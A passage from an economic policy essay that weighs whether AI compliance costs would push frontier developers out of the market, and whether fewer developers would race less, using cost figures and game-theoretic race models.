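| 6 | $11.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 5 | $15.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 4 | $21.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
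| 3 | $33.7 billion | $23.7 billion |
| 2 | $59.9 billion | $49.9 billion |

The sixth company leaves if compliance costs slightly more than $1 billion a year, but reducing the number to three requires a cost of more than $11.6 billion. Each departure lets the remaining companies charge more, so it takes a higher compliance cost to push out the next one. In the earlier version, total income stayed at $66 billion regardless of the number of companies, and $6.5 billion would have been enough to leave three.

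The result depends little on these particular figures. With six companies, F must lie between 1/64 and 1/49 of A²/b, and only three remain once F exceeds 1/25 of A²/b. Total fixed cost therefore has to rise to between about 2 and 2.6 times its starting level to leave only three companies.

Growing demand has the opposite effect. If A rises by 10%, gross profits rise by 21%, so every company can bear a 21% higher fixed cost. In a fast-growing market, a new rule may slow the entry of new competitors without removing existing ones.

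### What the model leaves out

A small compliance cost may remove the weakest company if it was about to leave anyway. If developers with nearly identical models compete mainly on price, their margins are thinner than in the table, so a smaller cost can remove one. Margins are higher when developers' models suit different customers, and removing one then takes a larger cost.

In the model, F is also an annual cost, but much of a developer's spending is sunk, meaning the company cannot recover it by leaving the market. A company that has already paid to train a model will keep selling it as long as sales cover the remaining costs, including compliance. It may not leave until it has to decide whether to train the next model.

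The economist John Sutton pointed out that leading firms choose much of their own sunk spending. In industries where research or advertising attracts customers, the leaders spend more as the market grows because each fears falling behind. A market ten times as large may have no more firms than before, since firms must also spend more to compete in it.

Compliance costs are less likely to force developers out if they can all cover them by cutting research. Suppose six developers each spend $10 billion a year on research, mainly to keep up with one another, and a rule costs each $0.5 billion. If they all cut research to $9.5 billion, research slows slightly, but their ranking doesn't change and nobody has to leave. However, a developer with a rich parent company might refuse to cut, and then the others would have to find the money elsewhere or fall behind.

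By the same logic, a cap on research spending could keep more companies in the market. If no developer could spend more than $8 billion, a company that could not afford $10 billion might stay.

### What frontier development costs

Anthropic, one of the leading developers, reported spending $7.33 billion on computing power and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in total operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). It reported spending another $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models.

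| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.33 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $5 billion |

Anthropic spends about $20 billion a year on computing, at the third-quarter rate reported in Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

Sutton's escalation is visible in these accounts. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once fully delivered, about five times the current rate. Some of that capacity will serve customers, so the fixed cost of staying at the frontier may rise by less. But if it rose fivefold and demand did not grow, the industry in the table would shrink from six companies to two. A rival's decision to build more data centres can therefore do far more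 to remove a developer than any law that now applies.

Some frontier developers fell behind or merged before compliance cost much. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek listed Inflection AI and Cohere among the leading laboratories for language models, but neither was among the nine developers within a year of the frontier in June 2026. Google also merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023. The price of chips and researchers is a more likely explanation for Inflection's and Cohere's decline than regulation, though either company could have fallen more than a year behind while staying in the AI business.

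Anthropic's finances show how much investors will pay to keep a company near the frontier, though it is among the richest developers and others may stay there for less. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter post by thezvi, reports that the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. In November it raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

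### What the current laws cost

The European Union's AI Act places the most developed set of duties on frontier developers. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025). The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering.

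The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimates that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models that take between 10^24 and 10^26 calculations to train. The Future Society, a think tank that wanted stricter duties, based the estimate on the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version then under negotiation, rather than the law that passed.

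Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The estimate would put its compliance costs at $8 million to $160 million a year. If the costs are mostly fixed, the lower figure is closer to correct for such a large company. But testing has become harder since 2023, because models can now carry out long cyberattacks as well as answer questions.

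Even the high figure would probably not remove a frontier developer. In the model, an industry has nine companies when the fixed cost falls within a range whose top is 21% above its bottom. If every point in that range is equally likely, a 1.34% increase has about an 8% chance of pushing out the ninth company and no chance of also pushing out the eighth.

Much of that bill may also pay for things the company would do anyway. The same question came up over the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software. The Center for Data Innovation, a critic of the law, calculated that those rules would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Ben Mueller, who wrote the study, counted quality management systems as a cost of the law. These systems cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission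 staff replied that counting them would be misleading because most companies making AI already had them.

Only the costs that a regulation adds to a company's existing spending can drive the company out of frontier development. A new start-up may have to build a compliance system that an established company usually has already. The leading AI developers already test their models and publish reports about them, so rules that require this may add little to their costs.

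California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, impose safety and transparency duties (Koonin 2026, *Regulating AI Development*). Complying with one such law would cost a developer $30 million a year if it hired 50 people at $400,000 each and spent another $10 million on outside help. That is 0.15% of what Anthropic spends on computing. If Illinois and the EU each required as much work, and none of the work overlapped between the four laws, the total would be $120 million, which is 0.6% of Anthropic's computing spending and less than the company earned in a single day in the third quarter.

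### Thresholds

Illinois' SB 315 has the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53. Such a threshold can discourage a company from growing past it, but usually not for long. Suppose a company keeps 66 cents of each extra dollar of sales, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026 after paying for computing to serve customers, partner fees and marketing. If crossing the threshold adds $30 million in compliance costs, the company is worse off until its sales grow another $45 million, or 9%. That takes six weeks for a company that doubles its sales every year and 11 months for one that grows by 10% a year.

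With a compliance cost of $200 million, the company must grow 61% beyond the threshold before crossing it is financially worthwhile. That takes about eight months at the faster rate and five years at the slower one. The threshold is therefore a serious obstacle only when the duties are expensive and the company grows slowly, and slow growth is unusual for a company about to reach the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that companies may also keep a model just below a threshold based on computing power, helped by uncertainty about what to count. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether to include the computing used in a training run that fails halfway and restarts, or in using one model to write the training material for another. Inspectors may then have to examine a company's training records just to find out whether the law applies to it, which would add to compliance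 costs without itself improving safety.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also show that a computing threshold can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, was better at coding than many frontier models but almost certainly fell below the 10^26-operation threshold in California's SB 1047. California's legislators also required that a covered model cost at least $100 million in computing, so that small companies wouldn't cross the threshold as computing got cheaper.

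### Licences, security and delay

Writing reports is among the cheapest duties a law can impose. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the regulation it supports could raise its compliance costs, change when it releases models and slow its growth. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reports that the company has also promoted a bill that would let the government block any model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

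Delaying model releases could cost a leading developer billions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If all of that growth depended on new models, a six-week delay to each release would have cut third-quarter revenue by about 16%, or $2.8 billion. This is an upper bound, since some of the growth came from customers using existing models more. Customers would also have had fewer reasons to leave if every rival had to wait too.

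Delay hurts a new company in a different way, because it has to pay its staff and rent its chips before it has anything to sell. The 29 new laboratories in *The Economist*'s count had raised an average of $0.8 billion each. A laboratory that raised that much and spent $40 million a month would last 20 months. If it had to wait 11 months for a licence, it would spend more than half its money before its first sale. Investors might give it more, but they would know the regulator could still refuse the licence.

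Strict security could also be expensive. If protecting a model against theft by a foreign government cost every developer slightly more than $1 billion a year, whatever its size, that would be enough to remove the sixth company in the table. The cost would add about 5% to Anthropic's spending on computing, and would be more than the average new laboratory has raised in total. Real security costs would grow somewhat with the number of staff and data centres, so the small company's disadvantage would be less extreme than in this example.

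Limits on research may cost the leading developers less than a delay would. In Gan's model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), halving the share of computing power used to make models more capable slows progress by 29%, not 50%, because extra computing brings diminishing returns. Gan assumes that customers would then wait longer both for better models and for the computing power that research will no longer need once development is complete.

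However, the developer may be able to sell the computing power it moves out of research. Tom's Hardware reports that demand for Anthropic's services has consistently exceeded its capacity. In the first half of 2026, the company earned nearly $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. Even if extra capacity brought in only half as much, moving $1 billion of computing from research to customers would raise revenue by about $3.4 billion. A limit on research that bound Anthropic and all its rivals could therefore increase Anthropic's profits for a while. But some chips may not be suited to serving customers, a risk that Gan notes in Anthropic's own filing.

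A ban on using the chips at all would be much more expensive. Most of Anthropic's computing contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Once payments under its largest contracts reach their full average of $103 billion a year, leaving the chips idle for six weeks would waste about $12 billion. That cost would grow with company size, so it would hurt the biggest spenders too.

### Lessons from data protection, banking and drugs

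Evidence from other industries is easy to misapply to frontier AI developers because the companies and products are so different. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covered huge numbers of small businesses, including makers of phone apps and website software. An app that brings in €40,000 a year may not survive a €30,000 legal bill. Anthropic spends roughly €30,000 on computing every minute. A law could therefore close many apps and keep others from starting, but that would be weak evidence about whether a frontier developer would leave.

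Customers' fear of liability may apply better to AI. A website owner can be held liable for what an outside vendor does with visitors' data, and so has a reason to prefer a well-known vendor even if a small one complies with the law. A hospital choosing an AI model might prefer a well-known developer for the same reason. Small developers could then lose sales because of a rule that exempts them.

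Banks often leave the market by merging. A small bank that cannot afford its compliance staff can sell itself to a larger one, which takes over its branches and loans. The number of banks falls, but most of the lending continues. Most of a weak AI developer's research would also continue after a merger. Some banking rules don't favor large banks much. For example, the amount of its own money that a bank must hold against losses grows with its lending, unlike the cost of preparing a report.

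Drug approval is the closest match for licensing AI models, since a company must pay for expensive trials before it can sell each new product. But a successful drug usually has years of patent protection in which to earn the money back, while an AI model has only a few months before rivals offer something as good. If one developer waited 11 months, the FDA's median drug review time, while its rivals carried on, its model would go on sale about 13 ECI points behind the leader, roughly where xAI was in June. The wait would therefore take up a much larger share of an AI model's useful life than of a drug's, unless the rule delayed rivals as well.

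None of these comparisons shows that today's AI laws will remove frontier developers. The drug comparison suggests that a slow licensing system could remove them, and the data protection comparison suggests that new companies would suffer first.

### Which developers would leave

None of the five American developers on the wide count seems likely to leave over a cost of $160 million a year. Google and Meta can pay it from their advertising income. xAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June, according to WGCU. OpenAI told investors that its revenue had reached $50 billion a year, according to Reuters' sources cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

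A rich parent company can still decide that its AI laboratory is not worth the money. Meta, for example, could stop training its own frontier model and pay for another company's, as Apple now does. Suppose Meta's model costs $12 billion a year and an equally good one from a rival would cost $11.9 billion. A compliance bill of $160 million would widen the gap from $100 million to $260 million, which could be enough to make Meta switch. But a small change in chip prices could have the same effect, and a company that values its independence may pay much more than the difference to keep its own model.

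New laboratories have the most to lose. A flat cost of $200 million a year would equal a quarter of the $800 million that each has raised on average. But fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product, so most are far below a $500 million revenue threshold. They would be vulnerable only to a rule without a revenue exemption, such as a licence that every developer needs before training a large model.

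Compliance costs therefore mainly remove developers with less money, and wealth has little to do with how careful a company is. The costs may force a careful laboratory with $800 million to close while hardly affecting a careless one with $100 billion. If the most reckless developer largely determines the danger, as assumed in one model of racing, losing the careful laboratory does not reduce it.

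Rules that require precautions put some extra pressure on careless companies. Suppose a law requires tests and security worth $150 million a year, plus $20 million of paperwork. A careful company that already takes those precautions pays only an extra $20 million, while a careless one that takes none of them pays an extra $170 million. If the two are equally short of money, the careless one is more likely to stop frontier development. Rich companies can afford to stay either way, but a careless one has to improve if the government enforces the law.

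Fines may not be large enough to make large developers comply. Under the AI Act, they can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The €15 million limit applies to companies with less than €500 million in sales, so a company with €50 million could owe 30% of its sales and might not survive a single violation. A company with €20 billion in sales could owe up to €600 million, and it might risk the fine if skipping required tests brought in more than that.

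### Developers outside the rules

American regulation might not impose compliance costs on the four Chinese developers, which were only seven to ten months behind the leader in June 2026. In the economic model, if two of nine developers leave, each of the remaining seven earns 56% more gross profit. If Meta and xAI left because of an American rule, the four Chinese developers would get the same increase as the remaining American ones, without paying to comply. They would also make up four of the seven remaining frontier developers, up from four of nine. In practice, many American customers would avoid Chinese services, so the Chinese companies would probably gain less.

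A law can reach some foreign companies through their sales. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the AI Act covers any developer, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. But a Chinese developer that finds compliance too expensive can stop selling in Europe and keep training models for other markets. That would leave Europe with one fewer supplier without reducing the number of frontier developers worldwide.

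Koonin, a fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argues that no country alone can limit which AI systems exist. Researchers publish the main techniques, companies can buy the chips, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in seconds. He says inspectors cannot easily tell a data centre that is training a language model from one that is forecasting the weather. In his view, national rules can make the companies they cover more open and accountable but cannot control development worldwide.

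This is convincing for models well behind the frontier, but less so for the leading ones. Koonin writes of hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries, and says that a determined person needs only a credit card and a cloud account, but Anthropic's computing power costs $5 billion a quarter. Gan also cites research suggesting that governments can detect and measure large amounts of computing power, and that cloud companies can distinguish training a model from using it. Governments could therefore probably find most frontier developers, but an American regulator would still have no authority over one that trained its models in China and sold them elsewhere.

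## Whether fewer developers race less

Compliance costs threaten new laboratories more than they threaten Google or Meta. But if a rule did push out one or two frontier developers, the others might slow down or race as hard as before.

Nobody can rerun the AI industry with fewer companies, so most of the evidence comes from game theory. Researchers specify what each developer wants and what it can do. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own, and repeat the calculation with a different number of developers. In most of the models, outcomes are better with fewer developers, but in one model two is often the worst possible number.

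### Teams of uncertain ability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with ability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with ability 0.6 and safety 0.2, whose AI then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

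Teams' abilities range from 0 to µ, so a higher µ means skill matters more compared with cutting corners. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, which is a lot if µ is 1 and much less if µ is 4. The teams also feel some enmity, e, towards each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

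Suppose first that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. The cost is a riskier AI, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

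s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(en)

If µ is at least the enmity e multiplied by the number of teams n, every team chooses complete safety. With µ = e = 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams.

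If every team knows the others' abilities, the best team wins, and the further ahead it is, the more safety it can choose without losing. With a lead of ∆ over the second team, it chooses a safety level of ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1. The average gap between the best two of n random abilities is µ/(n+1), which shrinks as teams join. When µ is no greater than e, the risk is therefore 1 − µ/(e(n+1)). If µ and e are both 1, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

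The result can reverse when each team knows only its own ability. A team with ability x then chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so only teams with low ability take risks. Averaging over the possible winners gives

risk = 1 − nµ/((n+1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1

risk = (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n+1)µⁿ) otherwise

With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. More teams make a low-ability winner less likely, and here this outweighs the extra pressure. But the same formulas show that the advantage disappears as the number of teams grows further.

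| Teams (µ = 4, e = 0.5) | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 9 | 11% | 28% | 41% |

In the middle column, reducing the number of teams from nine to five removes most of the risk, but reducing it from three to two increases the risk. With nine teams, even the most capable team feels enough pressure to skimp on safety.

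The last column probably fits frontier developers best, because they can compare their released models on the same public tests, though they know less about the models their rivals use internally. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that teams effectively didn't know even their own abilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is less convincing for companies with years of test scores to compare.

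These formulas also apply only if the teams in the smaller field are a random draw, but compliance costs tend to remove the weakest company. When abilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams affects safety. With µ = e = 1, the risk is 80% with four random teams and 83% with five, but removing the weakest of five leaves it at 83%. The risk would fall if one of the leaders left or the top two merged. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging mergers, which could include the leaders, so their advice gives little support to a rule that drives out the weakest company.

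### When the most reckless developer sets the risk

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, the economist Mattias Polborn (2025) compares AI with the wartime race for an atomic bomb, when some physicists feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In his model, each of N players chooses how few restrictions to place on its own version of the technology. Fewer restrictions make that version stronger, but if any player crosses an unknown limit, the technology destroys everyone.

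The most reckless player sets the level of danger, so any player with tighter restrictions can loosen them to match and improve its chance of winning without adding risk. Every player therefore ends up as lax as the one most eager to win.

Whether that player goes further depends on π, the value it places on winning divided by its loss from a catastrophe. At π = 0.1, a player would accept at most a 9% chance of catastrophe in return for a 91% chance of the prize. At π = 10, it would accept a 91% chance of catastrophe in return for a 9% chance of the prize. The pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to

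(N − 1)π/(N(N + π))

The table shows this term for different numbers of players, along with the lowest equilibrium risk of catastrophe if danger grows in proportion to laxness and each player's chance of winning is proportional to its own laxness.

| Players | Pressure, π = 0.1 | Risk, π = 0.1 | Pressure, π = 10 | Risk, π = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 2.3% | 0.42 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 2.1% | 0.51 | 34% |
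| 4 | 0.018 | 1.8% | 0.54 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.016 | 1.5% | 0.53 | 35% |
| 9 | 0.010 | 1.0% | 0.47 | 32% |

Adding players has two opposing effects. Each player is less tempted to loosen safety slightly, because doing so is less likely to decide who wins. But each player also expects a smaller share of the prize, so it has less to lose if a catastrophe ends the contest. When π is 0.1, nearly all of the loss is the catastrophe itself, which is just as bad for a player with eight rivals as for a player with one. The first effect therefore dominates, and the pressure to loosen safety is highest with two players. When π is 10, the prize makes up most of what a player could lose, and the pressure rises up to four players, then falls slightly.

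Polborn's proof that risk falls as players are added covers only values of π up to 1, and he argues that almost everyone would reject an even gamble between the prize and a catastrophe. That seems right if the catastrophe is human extinction, but it is less clear for a company whose worst loss is bankruptcy, because its owners could gain far more from winning than they could lose from an accident that mainly hurt other people.

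His formula also checks only whether a player would gain from a small change in laxness. With many players and a more decisive contest, a player can gain from a large change even when a small one wouldn't help. If a player's chance of winning depends on the cube of its laxness and π is 0.1, the formula puts the risk with nine players at 2.8%. One player could then gain by nearly doubling its laxness, and such jumps stop being worthwhile only at a risk of about 3.6%. That is still well below the 6.7% for two players.

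In this model, the effect of losing a developer depends heavily on which one leaves. Suppose four of five developers have π = 0.1 and the fifth has π = 0.5. On the assumptions behind the table, the risk is 6.8%. If the fifth, reckless developer leaves, the risk falls to 1.8%. If one of the four careful developers leaves instead, it rises to 7.7%, because the reckless one remains and has fewer rivals. Compliance costs tend to drive out the companies with the least money, not the least cautious ones, so they could produce either result.

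In this model, going from five developers to two increases the danger when π is small. A sole developer would take no risk, because it has nobody to beat, so going from two to one removes the danger.

### How much danger each lab counts

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, finds that adding labs makes the race more dangerous. His *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers the takeoff period, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. In the paper, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so in Gan's main case a delay reduces the danger.

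A lab's racing hurdle is the smallest reduction in danger for which it will accept one more month of delay. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe, and counts a reduction of 0.01 as 1%.

Suppose that if three labs all delayed by a month, the hazard would fall by 6%. A common rule would impose the delay, since waiting costs the labs only 0.25% of the value of their future profits. But a lab that delays alone achieves a third of the reduction, or 2%. It pays the same 0.25% for waiting and loses about another 2.5% through worse odds of winning the market. It refuses, because 2% is less than 2.75%. The full reduction would have to reach about 8.3%, three times 2.75%, before a lab agreed. In general,

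racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

Here r is the monthly loss from waiting, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning. Π is the prize for winning the market, and B is what each lab keeps, win or lose, if there is no catastrophe. Gan assumes Π is three times B. The hurdle is then 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four, compared with 0.25% under a common rule.

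| Labs | Share of computing spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These inputs are illustrative. The 75% for three racing labs is an assumption from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would race at the speed in that example, so only the other rows are results. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

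In the model, a rule that reduced the number of labs from five to four would not lower the risk, because four labs already put all the computing power they can into capability. Most of the benefit comes from going from three labs to two.

The main version of the model also assumes that each lab becomes less dangerous as others join. At any given level of research, three labs each carry a third of the industry's hazard and nine would each carry a ninth. Each lab then has less reason to worry about its own contribution. If the hazard of each lab is fixed instead, at the level it has when there are three, the hurdle becomes

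3r + 3κ × (N − 1)Π/(N(Π + NB))

That gives 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so each lab races hardest when there are three. In Gan's calculations, the total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five, because each lab adds its own risk. For example, if every lab kept half its computing power on capability research, the chance of catastrophe would be 60% with two labs and 84% with four.

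The fraction in this second formula is Polborn's pressure term with Π/B in place of π. Once each lab's hazard is fixed, the two models therefore imply the same effect of the number of rivals on the temptation to race. They differ on whether another equally reckless lab adds to the total risk. In Polborn's model, nine equally reckless developers are no more dangerous than one because they all face the same unknown limit, whereas in Gan's, each lab can cause a separate catastrophe.

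Each assumption fits a different danger. If nobody knows whether people can control AI above a certain level of ability, every company that reaches that level faces the same uncertainty, as in Polborn's model. If a catastrophe would start with a mistake, a theft or a badly trained model at one company, more companies mean more chances for it to happen.

### Sharing findings

Gan also describes a way to end the race without removing any lab. Suppose every lab immediately published its findings about making models more capable. No lab could then improve its odds of winning by researching faster. Each lab's research would also speed up all the others, so the lab would face all the danger it created instead of a fraction. In the model, the labs slow down to exactly the pace that a common rule would set.

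This argument for openness is surprising because critics usually say that publishing such findings speeds up AI. It works only if labs publish everything immediately. A lab that published after three months would have a three-month head start, and one that kept its best results private would again have a reason to race. The model does not account for foreign rivals also getting the findings. It also covers only catastrophes caused by AI escaping control, so it omits the danger that criminals or terrorists could use what the labs publish.

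### A fixed pool of money and chips

A year after his own paper, Polborn and two coauthors reached a conclusion closer to Gan's. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives.

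As a hypothetical example, suppose an industry has $60 billion to spend on speed and safety. Three firms with $20 billion each might put half of it into speed, leaving $30 billion for safety. Six firms with $10 billion each might put 70% into speed because each faces more rivals, leaving $18 billion for safety.

The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm expects to gain from building AGI. In larger markets, a firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

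The critical size also determines whether giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, more resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra on precautions, but above the critical size they make it more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and financially supporting those that remain.

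Compliance costs might also reduce the number of competitors, but they would take money from the companies that remain. Spending on tests and security would move resources from speed to safety, which the model supports, while spending on paperwork would leave less for both. The assumption of a fixed pool is also questionable, because investors keep adding money to the industry and a company that leaves may take its investors with it.

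Two other results from this model support measures that keep developers in the market. A firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer approach leads its rivals to slow down, and a cautious public project can make the race safer even though it adds a competitor. UChicago Harris also reports that firms may support regulation because a common limit frees them from the pressure to sacrifice safety. A developer could therefore have a commercial reason to want strict rules even if it doesn't hope to drive rivals out of the market.

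### Races that end quickly

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when safe developers can survive in a race. In their model, unsafe developers work faster than safe ones but risk a setback in which they lose everything. The researchers simulated 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. The results depend heavily on how long the race lasts. Unsafe developers do best when it is short and the final prize is much larger than anything they earn along the way.

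If every team in a short race is unsafe, the prize arrives s times sooner, but each team keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Every team would therefore be better off if all of them were safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, this is true when p is above 33%.

Suppose instead that one team is choosing for itself, and its only rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe team gets half the prize if the rival is safe and nothing otherwise, which averages a quarter. An unsafe team gets the whole prize if the rival is safe and half otherwise, which averages three quarters, but this is multiplied by s(1 − p). The team does better by being safe only when 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 78%. When p is between 33% and 78%, the teams race even though they would all do better if none did.

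Han and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for larger groups. Repeating the calculation with five teams suggests that the range in which they race against their own interests gets wider. If every number of unsafe rivals from zero to four is equally likely, a safe team averages 4% of the prize, because it gets a fifth when all four rivals are safe and nothing otherwise. An unsafe team averages 46%, multiplied by s(1 − p). Being safe is now the better choice only when p is above 94%, while the lower limit of the range stays at 33%. A setback risk of 85% would therefore be enough to keep two teams careful, but not five.

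This supports having fewer developers when the danger, p, is between 33% and 94%. Below 33%, the developers themselves do better by moving fast, and above 94%, even five of them have enough reason to be careful.

### When competition favours caution

In all these models, developers gain from speed. Competition can instead encourage safety when customers or courts punish mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost of the damage to its reputation. An agency that invests in making its chatbot safer has lower costs and can take customers from the others.

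The businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profits, because part of what each one gains is business taken from its rivals. In Gan's model, the motive to take business from rivals instead encourages labs to move too fast. The supplier of the language model may still invest too little in safety, since its customers keep part of the benefit.

This is weak evidence about frontier developers. The businesses that use the model compete with each other, but there is only one supplier, so the result does not show how several suppliers would behave. Tsoy also considers only minor errors, not catastrophes. A travel agency can see a rival's chatbot making embarrassing mistakes, but customers may have no warning that a model could escape its developer's control.

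Competition can also slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can make firms release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but that firms may also hold back and let a rival discover the dangers first. Removing the rival would take away that reason to wait.

How far behind a developer is may matter more than how many rivals it has. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind drove players to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, the developer furthest behind may be the most tempted to take risks, so removing it could help, but another company would then be last. Players in an experiment also lack the boards, lawyers and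 investors that influence companies.

### Removing a developer or binding all of them

Gan's model allows a direct comparison between removing a developer and imposing a common rule. Each row of the table starts from the same race between three labs.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No change | 75% |
| One lab almost stops its capability research, but stays | 57% |
| One lab leaves | 53% |
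| A head start becomes half as decisive | 49% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 6% |

Without a time limit, the common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, compared with 22 for removing a lab. However, it does so by stretching the takeoff from 18 months to 69, with almost no computing power spent on making models more capable. An American rule could hardly last that long if Chinese developers would catch up in about a year. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the rule does only six points better than removing a lab. The choice between the two is therefore much closer than it looks from the 6%, unless the rule also binds foreign rivals.

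But removing one of three equal labs is a much bigger change than compliance costs would likely cause. In this model, it would mean losing Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Losing a company well behind them would have less effect, and going from five equal labs to four has no benefit in the model.

The comparison also assumes that the prize stays the same when a lab leaves, but the remaining labs would be competing for its customers too. If the prize became very large, the hurdle for two labs would rise from 5.0% towards 8.0%. That is close to the 8.3% for three labs, so the two would race almost as hard as three do now.

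A lab that stays but almost stops its capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe nearly as much as one that leaves. Its rivals reduce their own capability research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. The lab could still check its rivals' claims and compete for customers, so the small extra reduction in risk from its leaving does not justify losing it.

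Making a head start half as decisive would reduce racing slightly more than removing a lab would. Governments might make a head start less decisive by making it easier for customers to switch to a model released later, though Gan does not estimate how much such a policy would help. He concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

A common rule sets the pace for all labs, so their number no longer affects how fast they go. The number can still affect the danger, as it can under the AI Futures Project's risk cap. If nine labs were each as dangerous as one of the three, the same slow pace would bring a 16% chance of catastrophe instead of 6%. Companies may also slow down without any rule, as Fudenberg and Koh find for two firms that face a shared risk of disaster.

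### Which assumptions favour fewer developers

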